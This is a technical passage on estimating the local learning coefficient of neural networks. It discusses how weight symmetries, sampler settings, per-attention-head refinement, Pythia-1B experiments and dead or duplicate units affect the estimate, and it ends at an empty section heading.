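For the chain at (10, 0.1), c is 0.1 and the new point is (1, 1). Both starting points now give an estimate of 0.40. The estimates are comparable but still wrong, because γ has not changed. Networks trained with weight decay should already be close to balanced, so they will gain less from this rescaling.

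For an attention head, a balanced pair comes from the singular value decomposition of C = ABᵀ, with the square root of each singular value assigned to each side. But if A or B has a higher rank than C, balancing this way moves the head to a different orbit. In the rank-2 example, it would turn the solution with λ = 20 into the one with λ = 19.5. A unit with batch normalisation has no outgoing weights to balance against, so the convention has to fix the length of its incoming weights. Doubling that length divides the curvature by four.

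Another approach, **projected sampling**, is to stop the sampler from moving along the orbit. For the chain, the orbit direction at (a, b) is (a, −b), divided by its length. At each step we compute this direction and subtract the part of the proposed move that lies along it. The gradient has no such part, because the loss is constant along the orbit, so only the noise and the pull need correcting. In a deep network, a weight between two hidden layers is outgoing for one unit and incoming for another, so the orbit directions of different units overlap and we have to remove them jointly by solving a small linear system.

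The pull no longer has to stop drift along the orbit, so γ can be smaller, provided nothing else is flat. But the curvature across the orbit is still 4 at one point and 200 at the other, so the step size still has to suit the starting point. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) used a projected sampler to avoid sliding off an unstable point. The projection blocked the direction the loss gradient had at the start of sampling, rather than the orbit.

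*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* measures distance between functions instead of weights, so the length of a small move is how much it changes the network's outputs on the sample. The chain's quotient space is the line of values p = ab, where the loss is (p − 1)² and the curvature is 2 whichever weights represent the function. With nβ = γ = 100, a sampler on this line would give ½ · 200/300 = 0.33 for both points. With γ = 1, it would give 0.4975 and would have no orbit to drift along.

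The construction works only on what the paper calls the regular set, where the orbit accounts for all the first-order flatness, as it does at Graziani's good settings. At a perfect solution in this set, if the data expose every change in the function, λ is already known to be D/2 without sampling. So the metric is unavailable at the solutions where structural degeneracy would be most interesting, but it could still help show how far λ̂ is from a known λ.

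Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. If a symmetry has multiplied a weight by c, the sampler multiplies that weight's gradient step by c² and its noise by c. This removes the instability but doesn't change the sampled distribution, including the pull. A preconditioned sampler on the chain would still converge to 0.40 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1). Making the two estimates agree requires rescaling the pull as well, which amounts to returning to a standard representative.

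Of the four methods, only preconditioning has a published test on λ̂. Nobody appears to have reported estimates from balanced weights, a sampler with the orbit directions removed, or a quotient metric.

### Tests where the answer is known

In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested how rescaling the weights of a small ReLU network affects the estimate of λ. They multiplied one layer's weights by a factor, divided the next layer's weights by the same factor, and estimated λ for each value of the factor. The estimate λ̂ stayed constant up to statistical error as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude.

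Furman and Lau needed preconditioning for their rescaling test. At (10,000, 0.0001) on the chain, with nβ = 100, the largest stable step size is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.008 at (1, 1). They could set the preconditioner by hand, using α² for one layer and 1/α² for the other, because they had applied the rescaling factor α themselves. In a trained network the corresponding factors are unknown, so a practical version would have to learn them during sampling. The test also rescaled whole layers instead of individual units. Neither account of the test gives the value of γ, and the curvature formula implies that the result can hold only if the pull was too weak to matter.

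Furman and Lau tested 545 random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 weights to 100 million. They randomly reduced the rank of half the weight matrices. Larger networks needed smaller steps, so the step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ as the number of steps rose from 10,000 to 50,000. They set γ to 1 and discarded the first 90% of each run. The estimates stayed close to the theoretical λ whether the sampler started at the solution that generated the data or at one found by gradient descent. Some runs diverged and produced no estimate.

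Deep linear networks have very large orbits, so this is good evidence that exactly flat directions need not make λ̂ inaccurate. But the conditions were favourable. Every layer's weights came from the same standard normal distribution, so the networks were close to balanced. Inputs ranged from −10 to 10, which makes the loss steep. In the largest class, the sampler would have needed about 50 million steps to spread fully along a flat direction. In 50,000 steps it moved about 0.03 along each flat direction, so these runs provide no information about long-range drift.

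Lau and colleagues also compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, using between 100 and 100,000 examples. The two samplers agreed at every dataset size. This is evidence that SGLD samples the intended distribution, but it would not reveal bias from γ, which would affect both samplers equally.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports a smaller check with less clean results. It used two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of varying width r. The theoretical value is λ = 100r − 0.5r², and the fitted curve was 87.3r − 0.43r². The curve has the right shape, and Lakkapragada considers it a good match, but both coefficients are about 13% too low. The curvature formula would give a gap of this size if nβh were typically about seven times γ.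 Unfinished sampling would also lower the estimate, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Nearly flat without a symmetry

Lakkapragada's other experiment shows that λ̂ can fall below λ even without any symmetry. The models were polynomials of degree up to 1,000 with one weight per coefficient, fitted to 500 points. These models are regular, so λ should be about half the degree. The estimates were lower than that for all three input ranges, and lowest for the narrowest, from −0.5 to 0.5.

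Restricting the inputs to a short interval makes some coefficients barely matter. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ is never more than about one millionth, and the curvature of the loss in its coefficient is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. With nβ = 80 and γ = 1, that coefficient contributes practically nothing to λ̂. If the inputs range from −1 to 1, the curvature is 0.049, and the coefficient taken alone would contribute about 0.40. Lakkapragada's explanation is that restricting the inputs creates singularities, because different polynomials can agree on a short interval. But different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, since their difference has only finitely many roots.

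(At degrees of 500 and above there is a further cause. There are more coefficients than data points, so some directions are exactly flat in the training loss, though not in the population loss.)

The subtraction method should leave zero for the polynomial, which has no continuous symmetry and whose λ is d/2. Using λ̂ in place of λ leaves a positive number that reflects the range of the inputs and the values of nβ and γ, and we might mistake this number for learned structure.

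### A network that learns zero

Dmitry Vaintrob has made the most detailed case that this happens in neural networks generally. The example in Vaintrob (2026), *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, is a network with one input, 128 tanh units, one output and no biases. It has 256 weights, made up of 128 input weights b and 128 output weights a. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the correct output is always zero. The network is exactly right when all its weights are zero. The Hessian is also zero there, so the curvature formula would give λ̂ = 0, and whatever the sampler measures comes from higher-order terms.

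The first step is to write the network's function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution. The loss is then the sum of the squared coefficients of these polynomials, or modes. Only the odd modes appear because tanh is an odd function.

These coefficients shrink very fast. Vaintrob computed them for random networks with input weights between −1 and 1. The rate depends on how far tanh can be extended into the complex numbers before it becomes infinite, a distance of π/2, so the square of the k-th coefficient is roughly exp(−π√k). A mode only affects the sampler if its squared coefficient is bigger than about 1/(nβ), so mode 100 has no effect until nβ is around 4 × 10¹³.

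The visible modes at a given nβ are the odd ones up to about (log(nβ)/π)². If each contributes at most 1/2, the contribution of a squared term, λ̂ can be at most about 2 when nβ is 10,000 and about 5 when nβ is a million. This ceiling grows as the square of log(nβ). Vaintrob guessed that λ̂ grows the same way and ran a sampler to check. The estimates fell close to a straight line when plotted against the square of log(nβ), although Vaintrob warned that sampling at such low temperatures (large nβ) is finicky and the measurement could be flawed. If the pattern is right, the complexity term in the free energy grows as the cube of log n, whereas singular learning theory predicts that it is λ log n.

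*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* gives the limiting λ as 64, which Vaintrob later agreed was a mistake. If all the output weights are zero, the input weights are free, which leaves 128 constrained directions that contribute 1/2 each. Vaintrob believed that the other solutions could not lower this value. A reader objected in the comments that λ is far smaller, and Sumio Watanabe made the same point by email.

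A volume calculation shows why. If all the input weights are smaller than δ, the x term in the output is at most of order δ, the x³ term at most of order δ³, and so on. If δ shrinks as t^(1/46), where t is the allowed excess loss, the terms from x²³ onwards are already within tolerance, so only the first 11 odd powers need to cancel.

- Confining the 128 input weights costs 128/46, or about 2.78.
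- Cancelling the power x^j costs 1/2 − j/46, because that term is already small. Over the 11 odd powers from 1 to 21, this adds up to about 2.87.

So λ is at most about 5.65. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives a general upper bound on λ for wide networks, which is about 8 for this network.

Vaintrob replied that the correction doesn't change the fundamental issue. That seems right for wide networks but not for this one. By the post's mode count, λ̂ would reach 5.65 when 11 or 12 modes are visible, at an nβ of a few million. That is a lot of data for such a small network, but far less than the data size "larger than the size of the visible universe" that the post claimed the singular limit requires. For 10,000 hidden units, the same reasoning gives about 100 modes and an nβ of around 10¹⁹, which no dataset will reach.

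Vaintrob concludes that the degeneracy in realistic estimates need not come from a singularity. He makes two exceptions: linear networks on highly symmetric tasks, along with shallow quadratic networks, and models with around 20 weights. The first exception matters for the evidence above because Furman and Lau checked λ̂ against theory in deep linear networks. Their success there is compatible with Vaintrob's conclusion about models outside the two exceptions.

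The predictions of singular learning theory can fail even for linear networks if the target has no clear rank. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* considers a two-layer linear network that has to reproduce a matrix as the product of its two weight matrices. The theory's prediction holds if some of the target's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are large. But the singular values of weight matrices in real networks tend to fall off gradually, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) for α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4, the thousandth is still 6% of the first. The essay argues that the prediction then fails even as a rough approximation, because no gap separates the singular values that could be treated as zero from the rest.

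### Sweeping nβ

These arguments suggest a check, which is to repeat the estimate over a range of nβ. If λ̂ reflects an exponent, it should level off. If more and more directions are coming into view, it will keep rising. The steps are:

1. Choose values of nβ evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and keep γ fixed. In the quadratic approximation only the ratio γ/(nβ) matters, so raising both together would show nothing.
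2. Reduce the step size as nβ rises, since the largest stable step is about 4/(nβh) for the steepest direction, and lengthen the runs to match.
3. Wait for the loss trace to flatten at each value, then plot λ̂ against log(nβ).

A plateau isn't proof that λ̂ has reached λ. The earlier example w₁² + 0.00000001 · w₂², where λ is 1, shows why when γ = 1:

| nβ | λ̂ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
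| 1,000,000 | 0.51 |
| 50,000,000 | 0.75 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 1.00 |

Anyone who stopped at nβ = 1,000,000 would see a convincing plateau at the wrong value. A rising λ̂ doesn't rule out a singularity either, because when the multiplicity is 2, λ̂ climbs slowly towards λ, by about 0.07 between nβ = 1,086 and a million. But that climb is small and keeps slowing, whereas growth as the square of log(nβ) would multiply the estimate by about four over the same range.

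The amount of data also limits how far the sweep can usefully raise nβ. Vaintrob notes that estimating the population loss to within ε takes roughly 1/ε examples. Once nβ is much larger than n, the sampler's results reflect accidents of the training set. The tanh example avoids this problem because it has a single input, so numerical integration gives the population loss almost exactly, which nobody can do for a language model.

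λ̂ is still meaningful. Vaintrob rejects the name "learning coefficient" for it but considers it a well-grounded measure of effective degeneracy at a finite scale. Panickssery and Vaintrob argued in 2023 that the free energy at a finite temperature is tractable to compute and relevant to generalisation. On this view, λ̂ counts the directions that matter at a given resolution, and a direction too shallow to detect with n examples should not add to the complexity of a network trained on n examples.

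That defence applies only to comparisons at a single resolution, and the ranking can change at another. Suppose one network has the loss w₁² + w₂² and another has the loss w₁² + 10⁻⁸w₂² + 10⁻⁸w₃². With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, λ̂ is about 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the second looks simpler, but in the limit λ is 1 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

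## Estimating one component at a time

A learning coefficient for a whole network combines the degeneracy of all its parts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) instead estimates the coefficient for one component, such as a single attention head, while holding every other weight at its trained value. The heads of one network usually have the same shape and therefore the same symmetries, and one choice of nβ and γ works for all of them. Much of the trivial degeneracy should then be common to every head and cancel when heads are compared.

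Split the trained weights w₀ into v₀, the weights of the component, and u₀, all the rest. Let Vol(t) be the volume of the settings v near v₀ for which L(u₀, v) is less than L(u₀, v₀) + t. The weight-refined learning coefficient is the exponent that governs this volume:

λ(component) = −log₂ [Vol(t/2) / Vol(t)], in the limit as t goes to zero

This is the earlier definition in a space with fewer dimensions. The data-refined learning coefficient keeps the full space and the same trained weights, but averages the loss over a chosen distribution, such as computer code. Combining the two refinements gives a coefficient for one head on one kind of text.

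The estimator needs only small changes:

1. Choose the component and the dataset.
2. At each SGLD step, compute the gradient on a batch from that dataset and add the pull and the noise as usual.
3. Project the step onto the component by setting every part of it outside the component to zero.
4. Compute λ̂ as before, with every loss taken on the same dataset.

### Which symmetries survive freezing

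When the other weights are frozen, a symmetry's flat direction remains only if it moves the component's weights and no others. In the chain y = abx, rescaling moves a and b together. With b frozen at 1, the loss is (a − 1)², so a alone has λ = 1/2, the regular value for one weight. The same is true of b alone. The pair also has λ = 1/2, so adding the two components' values gives twice the correct total.

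The attention head with embedding width 8 and head width 4 shows this error and the opposite one. Varadarajan and colleagues modelled their set-up on the weight-refined coefficient, so their λ of 24 for a full-rank teacher treats the query matrix A and the key matrix B as one component. Freezing B as well leaves the 32 entries of A. The product C = ABᵀ is then linear in A, and if the four columns of B are independent, the entries of A have linearly independent effects on C. The loss is a sum of 32 squares, so λ = 16. B alone also has λ = 16, so the separate coefficients add up to 32, compared with 24 for A and B together.

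The excess of 8 is half the dimension of the orbit. The changes to C from varying A and those from varying B share 16 independent directions, which the sum counts twice. When A and B vary together, their changes in these directions can cancel, and the cancelling moves make up the orbit. Freezing B removes the symmetry, since A alone has 32 weights and λ = 16, which is half the number of weights and so leaves no shortfall.

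With a rank-2 teacher and the two unused columns of A and B at zero, each matrix alone has λ = 8. Only the 16 entries in the first two columns of A affect C, because the other 16 multiply zeros in B. Twelve of these 16 flat directions are entries of the block V, which has no effect while S is frozen at zero. The other four come from the symmetry. They add combinations of A's used columns to its unused ones, a change of basis that leaves B unchanged. The λ values for A and B sum to 16, which is now below the joint value of 19.5.

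The same calculation for each teacher rank, with the unused columns at zero, gives:

| Teacher rank | A alone | B alone | Sum | Counted twice | Missed | Joint λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 17 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 24 |

The sum of the per-component estimates differs from the joint value because it counts some contributions twice and misses others. At rank 3 these two errors nearly cancel, so a sum close to the joint value is not evidence that the components are independent.

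A component's coefficient also depends on the weights around it. At the other rank-2 solution, where all four columns of A are independent, B can have the same weights as before and the head computes the same attention. But B alone now has λ = 16 instead of 8, because its unused columns multiply nonzero columns of A.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give smaller examples of both errors in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. One is the function a + b − ab at a = b = 1, whose squared error is u²v² when a and b change by u and v. Each weight alone has λ = 0, but together they have λ = 1/2. Another is the loss (y + x²)², which rises quadratically on either side of a smooth curve and has λ = 1/2. Freezing y at 0 creates fourth-power flatness by reducing the loss to x⁴, so x alone has λ = 1/4.

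They also prove that if the loss is exactly quadratic and the pull is the same in each case, the joint estimate for a group of components cannot exceed the sum of the separate estimates. If the sampling is sound, a joint estimate above the sum therefore points to higher-order terms such as the block VS.

### Where to cut

It makes sense to choose components whose symmetries act only on their own weights. A whole attention head is one example, since both changes of basis act only on its query, key, value and output matrices. Wang and colleagues studied heads in a network with embedding width 256 and eight heads per layer. At the usual head width of 256/8 = 32, a full-rank head has 2 × 32² = 2,048 flat directions among its 32,768 weights. Every full-rank head has the same number, so it cannot affect their ranking. If some heads leave part of their width unused, their orbits are smaller, and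 the contribution from symmetry no longer cancels exactly when heads are compared.

Cutting through a symmetry also makes the estimate more sensitive to where on the orbit training stopped. For the chain with nβ = γ = 100, the curvature formula gives:

| Solution | a alone | b alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All six entries should be 1/2. When b is 0.1, changing a barely affects the loss, so the estimate for a is close to zero. Anyone who compared the two weights at (10, 0.1) would conclude that b had learned something and a had not, although the network computes y = x at both points.

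### Sixteen heads in a small transformer

Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million weights, which they trained for about 50,000 steps on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They estimated the weight-refined coefficient of each of the 16 heads at checkpoints throughout training, which gives a curve over time for each head. They write 1:6 for head 6 of layer 1, counting both from zero.

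They classified the heads by behaviour, without using the curves. For each head, they replaced its output with its average over the data (mean ablation), collected the 1,000 tokens whose prediction suffered most, and checked what kind of pattern each token belonged to. This gave four types:

- Two previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, attend to the token just before the current one.
- One current-token head, 0:5, attends almost entirely to the current token.
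- Two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.
- The remaining 11, the multigram heads, predict common sequences of tokens, such as set phrases or a closing bracket after an opening one.

The curves started out alike and then diverged, and heads of the same type ended up with curves of similar size and shape. To test this impression, Wang and colleagues joined each head's curve on the Pile to its curve on code and grouped the results with K-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity. In layer 1, all four clustering algorithms they tried separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four groups, the multigram heads split into pairs, one of which was 1:3 and 1:5, the two heads that specialise in matching brackets and similar constructions.

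The match was looser in layer 0. With two groups, clustering put the multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads, perhaps because it attended to spaces early in training. Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye because the standard measures of cluster quality did not work well with only eight curves per layer. They also report that they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone.

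Among the multigram heads, those with higher final values had also memorised a larger number of distinct sequences. In layer 1, the heads with low values were those whose behaviour has a short description, such as induction or bracket matching. This is what one would want from a measure of complexity, and it would be hard to explain by symmetries, which are the same for every head of full rank.

### Changing the data

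On the Pile, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost identical values at the end of training. On code from GitHub, the values of the multigram heads fell and those of the induction heads rose, with 1:6 rising well above 1:7. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that 1:6 had specialised in the kind of repetition common in code. They then ablated each head, and the predictions that worsened most without 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters.

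The code curve for head 1:7 also peaked several thousand steps before the curve for head 1:6, and ablating one head at a time showed the same order in the network's ability to use earlier text.

But the rise on code is probably not a rise in λ. Suppose that code makes up a fraction p of the training data and that the targets are the network's own predictions, so that no change to the weights can improve the loss. The loss on all the data is then at least p times the loss on code, so any weights that keep the full loss below t also keep the code loss below t/p. As t shrinks, the volume of low-loss weights therefore shrinks no faster for code than for all the data, and λ on code can be at most λ on all the data. The argument is only approximate here because the targets were the actual next tokens, but it suggests that the estimate rose because the loss on code is steeper.

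At the settings Wang and colleagues used, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the estimate depends strongly on how steep the loss is. For example, if a weight matters only for code, where the loss is w², and code is a tenth of the data, then the loss on all the data is 0.1w². Both losses have λ = 1/2, but the estimates are 0.115 on code and 0.015 on all the data. So the data-refined estimate is good evidence about which data a head matters for, but poor evidence about how many of its directions are degenerate.

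Wang and colleagues also estimated the coefficients after replacing the correct next tokens with the predictions of a smaller, one-layer transformer, which can learn only fairly simple multigrams. Later in training, the coefficients of the layer 0 multigram heads on this target fell relative to their values on real text. This was surprising because ablation showed that these heads were still mainly involved in predicting multigrams. Wang and colleagues suggested that the heads had begun to pass information forward to the multigram heads in layer 1.

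A further experiment supported this for the bracket-matching head 1:5. Wang and colleagues removed only the layer 0 multigram heads' contribution to the input of 1:5. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the time of the predicted shift. The effect on brackets without nesting was small by the end of training.

### Other measurements on the same heads

The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, is one of several other quantities that might have given the same results. Restricted to one head at a time, it partly separated the types in layer 0 but was ambiguous in layer 1, where head 1:6 could equally have been grouped with the multigram heads. Its curves were noisy, with plateaus where λ̂ had clear peaks, and its results on code were inconclusive.

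Wang and colleagues argue that the agreement between the Hessian trace and λ̂ is unlikely to come from a shared mistake, because the trace uses second derivatives at one point and the sampler uses first derivatives at many points. The agreement is therefore useful evidence against numerical errors, but the two quantities are also closely related in theory. When nβh is much smaller than γ, a direction with curvature h contributes about ½ · nβh/γ to λ̂, which is proportional to h. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, this applies to any direction with curvature well below 6.7. If most of a head's directions are that shallow, much of its λ̂ is a rescaled Hessian trace.

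Wang and colleagues measured two more quantities for the whole network only. The first was the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is related to the Hessian but computed on text that the network generates. It followed the Hessian trace with more noise, and they dropped it. The second was the rank of the Hessian, which ought to be the most relevant of these measures because half the rank is a lower bound on λ. But a fixed eigenvalue cutoff of 500 and a cutoff of 7% of the largest eigenvalue gave different curves, and neither followed the stages seen in the other measures. They consider the result inconclusive.

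Ablation did better. Replacing a head's output with zero, with its mean, or with its output on a different input picked out the previous-token heads, the current-token head and the induction head 1:7 in all three cases. The other induction head, 1:6, stood out less than it did in the refined estimates. At the end of training, ablation using the output on a different input ranked the heads in nearly the same order as λ̂, and ablation usually takes less computing. In this network, λ̂ therefore added little to the ranking of trained heads, and its advantage was in the shapes of its curves over training.

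The pattern also held in three more networks that Wang and colleagues trained from different random starting points. Two of the four networks had two induction heads and two previous-token heads, and the other two had one of each. Using groups fitted to the first network's curves, they sorted most of the other networks' heads correctly. The exceptions were in layer 0, where a previous-token head in one network landed in the current-token group and the current-token head in another did not stand out.

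### How far to trust the values

Wang and colleagues caution that the estimator assumes w₀ is a local minimum of the population loss, which nobody can check in practice and which is unlikely in the middle of training. They also do not vouch for the estimated values, since nobody knows the true λ for a transformer, but they have some reason to believe that the ranking of the heads is right.

The first problem can make an estimate negative. Ji and colleagues consider a single weight with loss ½(w − b)², where the sampler starts from w = 0 instead of the minimum at b. Some samples then have a lower loss than the starting point. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, their formula gives a negative estimate when b is larger than about 0.13. Data refinement makes this more likely, because weights that minimise the loss on the Pile don't necessarily minimise it on code.

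One remedy, used by Ji and colleagues, is to measure how far the predictions move from those of the trained network, instead of from the correct answers. This makes the trained network an exact minimum, but the estimate then describes what it takes to preserve the network's behaviour, including its errors.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) offers a reason why ordinary estimates often look stable anyway. It proves that, under certain conditions, SGLD cannot distinguish the true loss from a simplified one that leaves out the finer patterns in the data. A network in mid-training may be near a minimum of the simplified loss because it has learned the coarse patterns and has not started on the finer ones.

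It is reasonable to trust the ordering, but this has not been proven. In the chain, two components with equal λ can have very different estimates, and the ranking of two networks can flip as nβ changes. Wang and colleagues ran four chains of 200 draws with step size 0.001 and γ = 200. At those settings, the sampler needs only about five steps to spread out even in flat directions, so it should have had enough time. Their bias therefore comes mainly from the strong pull. Repeating the estimates at several values of nβ/γ would show whether the order of the heads depends on it.

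### Simple heads and idle heads

A low value can reflect either simple learned structure or trivial degeneracy. The induction heads have low values and do important work with a simple rule. A head whose output the rest of the network doesn't use would also have a low value, λ = 0, because no change to its weights affects the loss.

Ablation distinguishes an idle head from an induction head, because removing an idle head has no effect, while removing an induction head raises the loss on repeated text. In principle, the effect of ablation and the local learning coefficient are independent. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is normally distributed with mean sθ, where θ is a weight with trained value 1 and s is a fixed number. The coefficient is 1/2 for every positive s, but the effect of setting θ to zero is s²/2, which can be any positive number.

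Ablating one component at a time can miss a component that has a backup. In the function a + b − ab at a = b = 1, setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, and each weight alone has λ = 0, so both weights look idle by either test. Setting both to zero changes the output to 0. The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B, an openly released language model, behave somewhat like this. Ji and colleagues found that removing all eight did far more damage than the eight separate removals added together. A group of heads that all look idle is therefore worth ablating together before discarding any of them.

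The type of ablation also matters. If a head adds the same vector at a given position whatever the text, replacing its output with the mean for that position changes nothing, even though the network may depend on that vector. Zero ablation would reveal this dependence, but it can also give later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

Another way to tell heads apart is to give each one a profile of many numbers instead of a single number. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses susceptibilities, which measure how a quantity tied to one head covaries with the loss on a particular token as the sampler moves the weights. In a model with 3 million weights and 16 heads, each token gets 16 susceptibilities. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computes them for 780,000 tokens in context, drawn equally from 13 parts of the Pile. An idle head should have susceptibilities near zero everywhere,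 and a specialised one should have large values on particular kinds of text.

### A billion weights

Ji and colleagues ran the largest test of component-wise estimates against known roles. They used Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP (a block of hidden units), for a total of 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. Ji and colleagues used only interventions to identify 26 components that carry out the task, and then compared the geometry with these roles.

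They first found that, with standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were no longer local. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this left the samples almost unaffected by the loss. The SGLD runs had also not settled, since the loss was still rising during the final 60 draws in about 90% of cases. Leaving out the earlier steps nearly doubled the typical estimate but hardly changed the order of the components, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two rankings.

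For their main results they accepted only samples that kept the predictions nearly unchanged, and within that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic. At the largest ratio of nβ to γ where they checked directly, the fourth-order terms typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%. In contrast, higher-order directions supply 5.5 of the 19.5 in the rank-2 attention head. So at the scales they could test, the estimate for a component of Pythia-1B was a count of steep directions, with no visible contribution from singularities.

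That count had no plateau. It grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in nβ/γ, and faster at larger values, because the curvatures decrease gradually, with no gap between steep and flat directions. Sweeping nβ therefore does not reveal a stable exponent here.

At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by their estimates gave much the same order as ranking them by the effect of zero ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, although Ji and colleagues had not identified the responsible components there. During training, changes in half the trace of a component's Fisher matrix correlated at 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating it. Most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model, since pairing each component with the typical ablation curve instead of its own gave 0.50.

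The count of steep directions was more specific to each component, but it was less useful for the 26 components that do the task. For those, its changes correlated with changes in the ablation effect at only 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the other 118. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the 26 growing stronger along directions that the data already constrained. The same thing happens in the model with output sθ, where raising s makes the weight matter more but leaves λ at 1/2.

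They also asked where a change in a component's value comes from. For 33 components, they built hybrid networks that took either the component's own weights, the earlier layers or the later layers from one checkpoint and everything else from the next. The component's own weights accounted for about a fifth of the change in the Fisher trace, the later layers for 44% and the earlier layers for 35%. Late in training the traces rose, even though the changes in the components' own weights would have lowered them. So a rise in one head's curve is weak evidence that the head itself has learned anything. The hybrid test can check this directly.

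## Removing dead and redundant units before estimating

An idle attention head adds nothing to λ, but its weights still count towards d. Idle hidden units cause the same problem, and there can be far more of them. In *Synaptic Stripping*, Whitaker and Whitley trained a network with eight hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on CIFAR-10. By the end, 6,052 of the 8,192 hidden units were dead, and about 93% of the hidden-layer weights were attached to a dead unit. Comparing λ with d/2 in that network would be a poor way to measure what it had learned. Deleting idle units before estimating λ would address this, but whether it changes λ depends on why a unit is idle.

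### What one unit adds

A ReLU unit with 10 inputs and 5 outputs has 11 incoming weights, counting the bias, and 5 outgoing weights, for a total of 16.

- A working unit adds up to 7.5. Rescaling makes one of the 16 directions flat, and each of the other 15 can contribute 1/2.
- A unit that never fires adds 0. Its input from the previous layer is negative on all the data and stays negative after any small change to the incoming weights, while the outgoing weights multiply zero.
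- A unit that fires but has zero outgoing weights adds 2.5. Its incoming weights have no effect while the outgoing ones are zero, but moving any of the five outgoing weights away from zero disturbs the next layer and raises the loss quadratically.

These values agree with the theory in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025). Aoyagi showed that a unit can be left out of the calculation if its output is zero on every input, both at the solution and throughout a neighbourhood of it. In the example y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are positive, the second unit's input is always below −1, so its four weights are left out. For the remaining units, Aoyagi's formula for a single hidden layer gives 7.5 for a lone working unit of the size above and 2.5 for one that contributes nothing to the output.

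Ablation cannot distinguish a never-firing unit from one with zero outgoing weights, because setting the output to zero leaves the loss unchanged for both. But the two kinds of unit affect λ differently. Suppose a network has 20 of these units in one hidden layer, of which 12 work, 5 never fire and 3 have zero outgoing weights. D is the number of weights minus one rescaling per unit, as before.

| Network | Weights d | D/2 | λ | Leftover |
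|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 units | 320 | 150 | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| Without the 5 never-firing units | 240 | 112.5 | 97.5 | 15 |
| Without the 3 zero-output units as well | 192 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Deleting the never-firing units corrects the parameter count without changing λ. Deleting the zero-output units changes both the parameter count and λ, so the resulting estimate is for a different network that computes the same function.

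### Two units that do one unit's job

Duplicate units are harder to deal with than dead ones because ablating either unit in a pair changes the loss. If two ReLU units have the same incoming weights and bias, their activations are identical, and their outgoing weights affect the next layer only through their sum. One unit with the summed weights could therefore replace both.

The redundant pair has 32 weights. The network's function stays the same if each unit's incoming weights are scaled by a positive factor and the outgoing weights adjust to compensate, which gives two free directions. Five more come from changing one unit's outgoing weights while the other's compensate. The remaining 25 directions add 12.5 to λ, provided the two outgoing weight vectors point in different directions, whereas two unrelated units would add 15. The merged unit adds 7.5, so merging the pair lowers λ by 5.

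If the outgoing vectors are parallel, the pair is more degenerate, because the effects of moving the two sets of incoming weights in opposite directions cancel to first order. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) constructed such a pair with smooth activations and found that the output changes only as the square of the separation, so the loss rises as its fourth power. With ReLUs, moving the thresholds apart by δ turns one kink in the output into two. The error is a bump of height and width about δ, so the loss rises as δ³. The volume calculation then gives 11.5 for the pair.

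In the discussion under *PSA*, Bushnaq offered a way to unify these cases by classing dead units as a special case of low-dimensional activations. If a layer's outputs are always zero along some direction, the outgoing weights along that direction are free. For a dead unit the direction is the unit itself, and for a duplicate pair it is the difference between the two units. This accounts for the five free outgoing weights in each case. A dead unit's 11 incoming weights are free because a ReLU is flat below zero.

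A dead direction may also be spread over many units. Shirodkar found such directions in a transformer trained on modular addition with GELU units (a smooth relative of the ReLU), where inspecting units one at a time would have missed them. A better way to find them is to check the covariance matrix of the layer's outputs for near-zero eigenvalues.

### Surplus units with smooth activations

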